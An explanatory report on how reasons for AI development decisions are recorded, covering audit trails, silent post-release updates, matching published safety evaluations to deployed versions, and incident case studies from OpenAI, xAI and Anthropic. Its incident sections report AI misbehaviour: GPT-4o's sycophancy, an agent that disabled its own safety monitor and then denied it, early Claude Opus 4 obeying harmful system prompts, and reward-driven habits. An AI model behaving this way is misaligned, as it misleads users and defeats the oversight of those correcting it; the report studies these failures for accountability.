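# Tracing the reasons behind AI development decisions from training to deployment

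## What is a decision rationale, and when do overseers look at an AI system?

The developer of a large AI model decides which data to train on, which behaviour to encourage, which test results are good enough, and what to change once people are using it. A decision rationale is the purpose of one such decision, the reasons somebody judged it acceptable, and the risks they knew about at the time. Some rationales are recorded in approval forms and test reports, but others are hard to find later. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, argue that after an error or a harm, organisations often cannot reconstruct who approved a release or why they made a particular change, because the information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

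People outside the development team, such as regulators and independent evaluators, mostly examine an AI system at checkpoints, which are scheduled assessments such as a test before release or a periodic audit. (Engineers also use "checkpoint" to mean a saved copy of a model.) A checkpoint can show how the system behaves at that time, but it may not show why the developer changed the system or whether the reasons for earlier changes still hold.

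### The life of a model and its checkpoints

In initial training, or pretraining, the developer gathers an enormous body of text and other data, filters it, and runs a process that sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. The developer must decide which sources to use and under what licences, what to filter out, and whether to start a large and expensive run. Ojewale and colleagues propose that developers log all of these decisions, including any waiver that let in a data source against the normal rules.

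Further training turns the raw model into something people can use. Staff and contractors write example answers or rank competing ones, and in reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued in a September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), though OpenAI called that an aspiration.

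Evaluation overlaps with training, and outsiders already take part in it. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams tested capabilities including offensive hacking, laboratory planning and scheming against overseers. OpenAI listed its testers in response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. They included the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and several independent laboratories, among them METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The assessors of OpenAI's o3 model received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. Access to the final candidates matters because the developer kept training the model after the early versions, so results from those versions may not apply to the model it launched.

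The company itself decides whether to release a model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the outcome. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had often asked for more data before a final review, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's governance.

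Staff may use a model long before the public does, so a review tied to release comes too late to cover that period. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research, when the company confines models to closed environments, and external deployment, when misuse by customers becomes a concern. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed companies rather than single models and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of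 when the companies release models.

When developers release a model to the public, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. It is much less clear when anyone should examine the model again after later updates. Abraham and Bucknall point out in *Silent Updates* (2026) that governance frameworks tend to use the terms "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when a change requires disclosure or a new evaluation.

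### What can change after release

Abraham and Bucknall sort these later changes into three layers. At the model layer, the weights change through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision).

The system layer is what the provider adds around the model's weights. It includes the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, and the filters that block certain requests or answers. It also includes the documents and tools the model can use, the routing that sends each request to one model or another, and the amount of computation the model may spend on an answer. A provider can change any of these in an afternoon without changing the weights.

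The surface layer concerns where people use the system. A company may offer one model both as a chat product and through a programming interface (API), which businesses use to build the model into their own software. The two can run different versions of the model, with different prompts and filters, and a chat product may switch models during a session.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" on its API since May 2024, but over nineteen months the model behind that name changed across ten documented releases. A business that used the name in its software would have moved from model to model without changing its own code. Microsoft's Azure service sells access to OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently depending on where the customer bought it. Neither case has to involve concealment,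 and DeepSeek listed its upgrades in public release notes. Abraham and Bucknall, who later scored providers on their disclosure, reserve the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) treats an AI system's behaviour as the product of a bundle of components: source code, model version, instructions, tool definitions, retrieval settings and the environment in which everything runs. The other components can change while the source code stays the same. Test evidence therefore applies only to the bundle that was tested, and it no longer applies after a change that the test didn't cover. Azarang describes a software pipeline that approved an AI system for its next stage using evidence that could not be matched to a specific release. The identity field was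 empty in all fourteen evidence records, and the only remaining identifier was the same for two different releases. The cause was a wiring error that took less than a week to repair, but none of the pipeline's own checks had caught it. Azarang adds that ordinary software records are enough if a team fixes the model version, keeps its prompts with its source code and gives the model no changing tools or documents.

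### One small change, recorded four ways

Ojewale and colleagues work through an invented example that is useful for examining rationales more closely. A bank takes a language model from a supplier, trains it further on old customer-service transcripts and deploys it as BankGPT, an assistant that answers questions about mortgages. Human loan officers keep the formal authority to lend. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant steered them to a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then found unsuitable.

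Suppose the bank's engineers had edited one sentence of the assistant's instructions some weeks earlier. The original instruction was to describe the mortgages in general terms and refer the customer to staff. The new one allows the assistant to name the product that seems to fit best.

The purpose of the edit was to stop customers giving up before they reached a loan officer. Its justification was that compliance staff had read a batch of test conversations and found the suggestions suitable, and that an officer would still check every application. The bank also knew of a risk, which was that hardly any of the test customers had irregular incomes. One of these three parts of a rationale can be sound while another is weak or missing. A change with a sensible purpose may have a weak justification, and a team may have good grounds for a change but fail to record a risk it accepted.

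The bank could keep several kinds of record about this edit, and they would hold quite different things.

| Kind of record | What it would hold for the edited sentence |
|---|---|
| Log | On 3 March at 14:05, instruction set 12 replaced instruction set 11 for customers in the pilot group. An engineer's account made the switch. |
| Provenance record | Set 12 is set 11 with one sentence rewritten. It runs on the bank's own version of a named supplier's model, which the bank trained on a named collection of transcripts. |
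| Explanation of how | The new sentence leads the assistant to pick one product by matching the income the customer types in against the catalogue. A customer who types in an unusually good month gets a mortgage sized to that month. |
| Justification of why | The bank judged the change acceptable because compliance staff approved the test conversations and a loan officer still checks each application. |

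Software can produce the log and most of the provenance record by itself, but a person has to supply the justification. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish passive record-keeping, in which a system automatically notes events and inputs, from active record-keeping, which needs human input. Their example of the active kind is the commit message, the short note that a programmer attaches to a change in code. They also distinguish between records *from* a system, which show how it ran, and records *about* it, such as risk assessments and notes on how people built and commissioned it. Most of a decision rationale consists of records about the system.

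Ojewale and colleagues propose to keep both sorts in one chronological file. Alongside the automatic entries, the file would record human decisions: an approval, a waiver of some standard control, or a formal statement, for example that an evaluation was complete. The person responsible for each decision enters their name, the reason, the versions it applies to, any limits, and references to supporting documents. A chain of cryptographic fingerprints links the entries so that a reviewer can detect a later deletion or alteration, but a reason that was vague when it was entered stays vague. Ojewale and colleagues also say that such a file can establish the order of events but not that one caused another, so the bank would still have to study its logs and interview staff to learn why this customer got bad advice.

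Sources differ on how much of this counts as traceability. In its plainest sense, the word means the ability to link a system's present state to the components, tests, decisions and people that produced it. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses a stricter definition, which requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. Azarang prefers a separate word, "justifiability", for whether the evidence available at the time was enough to permit the next step, and notes that only this kind of check can return a "no". Azarang's check is deliberately mechanical. It can confirm that an approval came after the evidence and covers the right version, but it does not assess whether the approver had thought about it.

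### Why a forum would ask for old reasons

Whoever does want to know that needs somebody to put the question to, and some standing to ask. The usual account of this relation comes from the study of public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European institutions, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be as formal as a fine or as informal as a ruined reputation, but they must be possible; otherwise the actor is only supplying information. For the same reason Bovens does not accept transparency as a substitute, since a published document need not face scrutiny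 from any particular forum. (The word has a looser use too, as praise for an organisation that behaves responsibly, which Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, sets apart as accountability "as a virtue".)

Chappidi and colleagues apply this model to AI. Overseers of AI companies vary considerably in how well they fit it. OpenAI's board committee fits well because it asks for data and, according to Not For Private Gain, can halt releases. Outside assessors are more like the audit offices in Bovens's account, which can expose a failing but usually leave others to act on it. Their access has grown quickly. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that a team from METR was getting access like that of an employee. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant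 to them, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, including METR, under rules that provide for discussions with employees, which may reveal reasons that no document contains.

The public sees less of the evidence than outside assessors do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could help rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it did. Still, anyone who wants to act on the findings has to take much of the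 reasoning on trust.

Even a forum with good enough access to run new tests has reason to care about why past decisions were made. This is partly because the definition requires the actor to justify its conduct, whereas a test measures the system. When the BankGPT customer complains, the bank's regulator will want to know whether the bank knew about the gap on irregular incomes and went ahead, or never considered it. These are different failings, but tests can't distinguish them because the assistant gives the same answers in both cases.

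The other part is practical, since any test samples only a few of a vast number of situations, and somebody has to choose which. If a test already covers a danger directly, the old reasons probably add little to it. They are more useful when the system's circumstances have changed. Suppose that six months after the edit, the bank lets BankGPT issue conditional mortgage approvals without a loan officer checking them. Nobody changes the sentence about naming a product, and when the evaluators rerun the original test conversations, the answers are as suitable as before. But the bank had accepted that sentence partly because an officer would check every application. An evaluator who had the original justification as well as the two sets of results would know to ask what replaced the officer.

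## Can an outsider match a safety evaluation to the system in use?

The evaluator in that last example could use the bank's old justification only because the bank's files showed which version of BankGPT it concerned. Most customers, regulators and researchers have only a published safety evaluation and a running service, and must first work out whether the evaluation covers the system in use. If it doesn't, the developer's reasons for approving the evaluated system may not apply to the one people are using.

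### From a published test to a running model

Abraham and Bucknall checked how much an outsider can learn from public information. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, that serve models from several developers. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about a provider's public documents and API, plus four for hosts only. Topics include version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and whether customers may publish test results.

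One rater did all the scoring and linked each score to a passage in a source. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed. When every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched archived pages and technical references for a counterexample. Most of the documents they cite date from May 2026 or earlier, so the scores do not cover the newest models.

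OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points out of 37, and Meta lowest, with 8. The individual answers are more informative than the totals, especially those on what Abraham and Bucknall call the chain of custody, a term borrowed from the handling of physical evidence. They checked whether each provider's latest safety evaluation named a unique identifier for the version tested, whether customers could still reach that version through the API, and whether the evaluation described the tests well enough for somebody else to repeat them. No provider met all three conditions for a complete chain.

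| What an outsider could find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| A documented way to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| A list of which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| The exact tested version, named in the safety evaluation | 1 (in part) |
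| A way to verify that the running system is the tested one | 0 |

Even when a developer publishes a lot, an outsider may not be able to match a safety evaluation to the system in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 runs to forty pages and gives safety scores by category for several variants. It calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are family names, and the version behind a family name can change. Through its API, OpenAI sells fixed versions, called snapshots, with dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not state which snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor whose client uses the August snapshot can only guess whether they apply. OpenAI's usage policies don't help, because they cover the whole service rather than particular versions.

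Anthropic came closest to a complete chain. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that Anthropic ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and its developer documentation gives that snapshot a fixed identifier. Abraham and Bucknall gave only partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Reporting the worst case is cautious, but a particular score may not describe the released model.

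The zero in the last row partly reflects a strict test. To pass, a provider would have to let outsiders verify, without relying on its own label, that the weights, system prompt and filters behind its API match the ones it evaluated. A customer who takes Anthropic's word can already match Opus 4.7 to most of its evaluation, but a regulator who suspects misreporting has no way to confirm the match. Even a customer who trusts OpenAI can't do the same for GPT-5, because the system card doesn't identify a snapshot. OpenAI could make that possible by adding one line to the card.

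One of the seven hosts, Replicate, already offers stronger identification. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a short string computed from the files, so that any change to the files produces a different string. An evaluator can publish the hash of the tested deployment with the results. Replicate keeps old versions available, so a customer who requests the same hash months later should get exactly the same files. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files it lists, and the hash does not cover a filter that somebody adds outside them. Even so, Abraham and Bucknall reasonably take Replicate's hashes as proof that providers usually omit such identifiers by choice, not because of a technical limit.

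An evaluation is harder to match to the system in use when a customer buys the model from a host. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Groq serves the same weights but does not disclose its precision, and the other five hosts do not disclose theirs for the models they serve. Precision can affect a model's answers, so an evaluation of the model on one host may not fully apply to another. Hosts also retire models on their own schedules. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Bedrock listed it until 10 September, so some customers could have relied on its old evaluation for another 143 days.

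An outsider who can't match the documents could instead rerun the published tests on the running service. A large difference in the results would suggest that something had changed, although similar results would not prove that the system was the same. Few outsiders can do this, however. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that only IBM had released the code and prompts needed to reproduce its risk evaluation. Contracts are another obstacle. Six of the nine providers on the Silent Updates Scorecard either forbid benchmarking outright, as Cohere does, or forbid competitive uses in terms broad enough to discourage it.

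Researchers have also built tools that use the pattern of an API's answers to detect when the model behind it has changed. A customer who used such a tool would still have to find out which evaluation, if any, covered the new version.

### Four things that have to match

Azarang breaks down the question of whether the tested model is the running model into four conditions that must hold when an organisation moves an AI system from one environment to another, such as from testing to live use. Artifact continuity requires that the organisation deploy the exact software package it evaluated. Behavioural continuity extends this to the whole set of components that shape the system's behaviour. Evidence continuity requires that the test results came from that set, not an earlier one. Authority continuity requires that someone entitled to approve the system did so for its actual use, and in the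 right order relative to the evidence.

BankGPT could fail one of these conditions while meeting another. Suppose the bank retrains the underlying model on newer transcripts but doesn't change the assistant's software package. The unchanged package satisfies artifact continuity, but behavioural continuity fails because a different model now produces the answers.

The bank notices, tests the new combination and deploys exactly what it tested. But the approval form still cites the compliance staff's reading of conversations with the old model. The bank has results for the system it is running, yet the evidence offered for the decision is about a system that no longer exists. Somebody then corrects the form. The first three conditions now hold, but authority continuity fails because the manager had approved the assistant only for the pilot group and an engineer had switched it on for every customer.

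If the manager signed on Monday and the test results arrived on Wednesday, the results cannot have been the reason for signing, even if the form lists them as the reason. A computer could catch this by comparing two timestamps. Azarang found no platform or framework that requires this check before release, although many platforms record both dates.

A test environment and a live one are supposed to differ in some ways, such as the label that identifies where the software is running, so a check that required the whole bundle to be identical would reject every release. Azarang therefore lists in advance which items must stay the same (the source code, instructions and model, for instance) and which may vary. Someone has to sort the items by judging which could affect the system's behaviour. If they wrongly allow an item to vary, the check could pass a system that has changed in a way that matters.

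Azarang then surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms to see whether organisations get the records they would need for such checks. Twenty of the platforms build and release ordinary software, and 27 serve models or run AI agents. Azarang mainly looked at whether each platform records a content hash of the full bundle by default, and found that none did.

Sixteen of the 27 AI platforms give the configuration, or most of it, a fixed version number by default. This helps anyone reconstructing events, but the number's reliability depends on the system that assigns it. In Google's Vertex AI, a saved revision of an agent stores the addresses of files rather than their contents. On Vercel, a team can change its routing rules so that a different model answers, while the deployment keeps the same identifier. Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine, comes closer to identifying the full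 configuration. Its hash covers the weights, prompt template, system prompt and parameters, but not the serving configuration.

The AI platforms also do worse at recording approvals. Eight of the 27 record by default who approved a deployment and when, compared with 13 of the 20 ordinary software platforms. Azarang explains that many AI platforms have no separate approval step to record, only the deployment itself. On such a platform, an investigator could learn who deployed the system but would have to look elsewhere for evidence that anyone had weighed the decision.

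The details of this survey warrant caution. Its single author, Azarang, used Anthropic's Claude models to grade each platform twice, with the first set of grades hidden during the second pass. On the AI platforms, 78 of 108 grades matched. The match was closer on the hash question, at 23 of 27, and the second pass alone also found no platform that recorded a full hash by default. Because the models were similar, both passes may still contain the same mistakes. The survey also covers what platforms document, which can differ from what they record. The repository with the raw grades was private when Azarang wrote the paper, but Azarang committed to releasing it with the preprint.

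The AI platforms publish too little for an outsider to test whether organisations actually keep the promises in their release procedures. Azarang tested this on 30 public software projects on GitHub instead. Half of them had adopted tools that produce an attestation, a signed statement that ties a released file to the process that built it. In five of these fifteen projects the public evidence bore out the whole claim, and in two it fell short. The other eight were impossible to judge, in seven cases because the release page held only source code and no built files to check. (Azarang adopted the rule for such cases after the first round of grading, following an outside review, and disclosed the change.)

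The built files for those seven projects may well be on public package registries with valid attestations attached, but the study didn't look there. Of the seven projects that outsiders could check, five passed, so the larger problem was that the promise and the proof were in different places with no link between them. The other half of the sample, popular projects chosen for comparison, included five that required both an automated test and a human approval. Outsiders could confirm only the approval from the public records. Thirty projects on one platform are a small sample, and none of the results concern the behaviour of an AI model. They do show that real projects, like the invented banks, can meet some of the four conditions without meeting the others.

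### Change logs and customers' reviews

An outsider who knows that a system has changed would naturally look for the reason in the provider's change log. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 companies in their index publish one. But six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for customers to tell which entries apply to the model they use.

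Having a change log is also an easy test to pass. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether the logs describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, rather than just launches and new prices. Three or four of the nine providers do this (the paper's text and score disagree), and only two flag changes relevant to safety. So most customers can learn from a change log that a new model exists, but not that an old one has started to refuse different requests.

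The Transparency Index has a similar pattern. On average, companies earned 69 per cent of the available points for information about release, which includes terms of use and change logs. They earned 43 per cent for monitoring after deployment, which includes incident reporting and protection for outside researchers. They earned 29 per cent for information about the model's impact and 25 per cent for data on its use. The average total fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter. The drop in cooperation is clearer. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before.

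One of the index's indicators comes close to measuring whether companies give a rationale. Eight of the 13 companies list the safeguards they put into a model during later training, but only five state which risk each safeguard addresses. Wan and colleagues point out that without this information it is difficult to determine why a company adopted a safeguard, or to test whether it works. Later changes are also harder to judge, because outsiders who don't know what a removed safeguard was for can't tell which risk to test for again.

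Customers also have a part in keeping up with changes to the AI they use. In a 2026 paper, Sharma proposes a measure called the Governance Decay Rate, which divides the number of documented changes in a vendor's AI by the number of reviews a customer completed. A bank that reviews its supplier once a year might find its ratio worryingly high. But the count of changes comes from public change logs, so a vendor could lower its customers' ratios by documenting less. A plain count also gives a minor change in tone the same weight as a change in what the model refuses to do. The measure may help a customer decide how often to review a system, but it would be a poor way to compare vendors.

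### Private records, and what a match cannot supply

These studies all rely on public information, so they reveal little about what companies keep internally. OpenAI, for example, may know exactly which snapshot it tested under the name gpt-5-thinking. Abraham and Bucknall state that a low score reflects missing public evidence and is not a finding of misconduct.

Companies probably hold more information than they publish. When the Transparency Index first asked companies for reports, in 2024, they released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. At least some of that information must have existed before the Index asked for it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes voluntary commitments and recent legislation as increasingly focused on private disclosure. A government office or an embedded assessor may therefore be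 able to match an evaluation to a running system when the public can't. Whether they can in practice depends on whether the company's internal records connect the test, the approval and the release. Those links were missing from the pipeline that Azarang examined.

Even a perfect match between an evaluation and the system in use wouldn't reveal the reasons for the developer's decisions. If OpenAI added the dated snapshot to the GPT-5 card, the auditor could attach each safety score to the right version, but still wouldn't know why OpenAI considered the scores good enough. Similarly, a content hash on BankGPT could prove that the rewritten sentence was in force on the day the customer got bad advice, but it wouldn't show how many test conversations, if any, the compliance staff had read beforehand.

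## When has the reason for a change been lost or come out late?

The bank's regulator can ask to see the files on BankGPT, but the public almost never sees the equivalent files at an AI company. After an embarrassing failure, the company sometimes publishes an account of what it changed and why. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have published enough to reconstruct several changes from 2025 and 2026. In one case, staff had a good reason to hold back an update, but the company gave that reason too little weight. In others, an employee changed a system without authority, or a system was changed by accident.

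In each case, a continuous record, with a dated rationale for every change and links to the earlier ones it relies on, might have prevented the failure, shortened the search for its cause or made no difference. We can only guess which, and the sample is skewed. Companies mostly explain failures that users have already noticed. If a good record led a team to drop a bad change before release, there was no failure to explain, and nobody can explain a change whose reason has been completely lost. The companies also wrote these accounts afterwards, with their reputations at stake, so the reasons they give may differ from the ones they acted on.

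### OpenAI overrode its testers

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The Decoder (2025) reported at the time that OpenAI promised better use of saved memories, stronger skills in science and mathematics, and more productive conversations. OpenAI published no official change log. Users quickly complained that the model flattered them, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the sycophancy and began withdrawing the update the next day.

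OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update was meant to improve the model's default personality. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a much fuller account. It explains that OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and that their relative weight shapes the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and the other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

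OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Some expert testers who talked with the model before launch said it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these few people's impressions against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

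How much the company knew about the risk is less clear. OpenAI wrote that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gave a different account. It reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. A record written before the launch would have settled the question. Instead, the details in the investigation came out in November, seven months after the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that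 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither account identifies who gave the final approval.

A continuous record probably wouldn't have stopped this launch. The company already knew the testers' concerns, so writing them down would have added no information. People who trusted the A/B test enough to launch would probably have cited it in the record and gone ahead, though somebody might have hesitated before signing an entry that listed the concerns next to the reasons for ignoring them. A record also wouldn't have saved much time on the diagnosis, which took about a week.

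When OpenAI chose a replacement, it went back to a version of ChatGPT from late March and told users that its responses were more balanced. Yet Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those included the March version. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company should have told users this in April.

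### Who could change Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025 Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, according to Newsday (2025).

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody edited Grok's system prompt again, and Grok began to answer questions about baseball and television with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. Nearly two days later, xAI explained that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the edit had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. As a result, nobody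 approved the edit or had the chance to raise its risks in a review.

xAI's explanation gave the time and effect of the edit but not the employee's purpose. Outsiders had reason to want the motive, because Grok's answers echoed views that Musk had expressed publicly. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI also did not say what had happened to the staff involved. When CNBC asked Grok whether somebody had programmed it to promote the idea of "white genocide", Grok said no. Such denials are weak evidence, even from an AI system that made the change itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that weakened a safety monitor and then denied it.

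xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to edit the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. Within two months this public record ran into trouble. Over the weekend of 4 July, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported, xAI added a published instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler.

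In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to other code, rather than the new instruction that anyone following its published prompts would have suspected. It said the update, made on the night of 7 July, had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. To find which ones were responsible, engineers ran ablations, removing or varying lines to see how Grok's answers changed. One of the lines they identified described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company had offered as a remedy in May, and he blamed its practice of updating them by hand. The published instruction and the old one push Grok in a similar direction, and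 the public evidence doesn't establish how much each contributed.

A technical control that blocks any prompt without a matching approval would have stopped the edits in February and May. This amounts to enforcing Azarang's authority continuity. A record alone would not have prevented the edits, because an employee who bypasses a review can also leave the log empty. Diagnosis was probably not the difficulty in May, because xAI knew the time of the edit to the minute.

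In July, by contrast, xAI described the return of the old instructions as unexpected and did not accuse anybody of acting without permission. Somebody at the company had presumably retired those instructions earlier. If that person had noted that a particular line made Grok offensive, the engineers could have started with that line, but a note saying the change was only tidying up would not have helped them.

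### A dataset left out by mistake

In May 2025, Anthropic described a different kind of accident in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Before release, its staff found that early versions of the model obeyed harmful system prompts. This mattered because businesses write their own system prompts when they build products on Claude. In simulated tests, a version told to act as a dark web shopping assistant would order fentanyl and stolen identity information, and it tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had mistakenly left a dataset out of the model's later training, the only one in that stage that contained harmful system prompts.

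Nobody approved the omission, and it had no purpose to trace, but a record of the dataset's purpose could have exposed the mistake. If Anthropic had compared the list of data used in training with the list it had planned to use, the missing dataset would have stood out, perhaps before training began. But teams also drop datasets deliberately, so a reviewer who sees only a missing name may assume that somebody had a reason. A note that this was the only data on harmful system prompts would have made the gap look serious and helped the reviewer decide what to test.

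Finding the omission sooner would not have fixed everything. Anthropic did not think it was the sole cause, and the remedy took several changes to its training methods. Fortune (2025) left out this caveat and reported that restoring the dataset had largely solved the problem. An engineer who relied on that report could wrongly conclude that a later model was safe from the same fault as long as its training included the dataset.

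The release checkpoint worked here, because tests revealed the behaviour before the model's public release. In one test, a system prompt instructed Claude to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early versions of the model almost always complied, while the final version complied about as rarely as previous Claude models.

A warning from Apollo Research, an outside company that tests models for deception, was harder to resolve. Apollo had examined an early version of the model and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic attributed Apollo's findings largely, but not entirely, to the fault with system prompts, which it had not yet corrected in that version. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and relied instead on similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. The card thus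 gives a public reason for going ahead despite the warning and discloses the gap in the evidence. Repeating Apollo's tests on the final model would have done more for safety than a longer explanation.

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how OpenAI took months to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Staff first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, when the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the increase didn't seem alarming. Months later, with GPT-5.4, they noticed that most of the mentions came in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions. OpenAI had trained the model for that personality with a reward for playful language, and the reward turned out to favour metaphors with creatures in them. The habit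 then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time staff found the cause, and they had to add an instruction to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to suppress the habit.

OpenAI knew what the reward was for but had not connected it to behaviour that appeared in other settings and later models. Nobody could reasonably have listed goblins as a known risk. OpenAI explains that developers may reuse a model's own answers as training examples, which can reinforce such a habit, and it found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's training data. A provenance record linking those examples to the models and rewards behind them might have shortened the search for the cause, and could have helped staff filter the data before training GPT-5.5.

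### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, complained that it had gotten worse. On 23 April Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| Introduced | Change and purpose | Evidence beforehand | What went wrong | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
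| 4 March | Reduce the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to cut long delays | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter delays on most tasks | Users found the tool less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Clear old reasoning once when a user resumes a session after an hour idle, to save time and cost | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful | 10 April |
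| 16 April | Add strict word limits to the system prompt, because a new model was wordy | No decline in several weeks of internal tests | A broader set of tests later found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation | 20 April |

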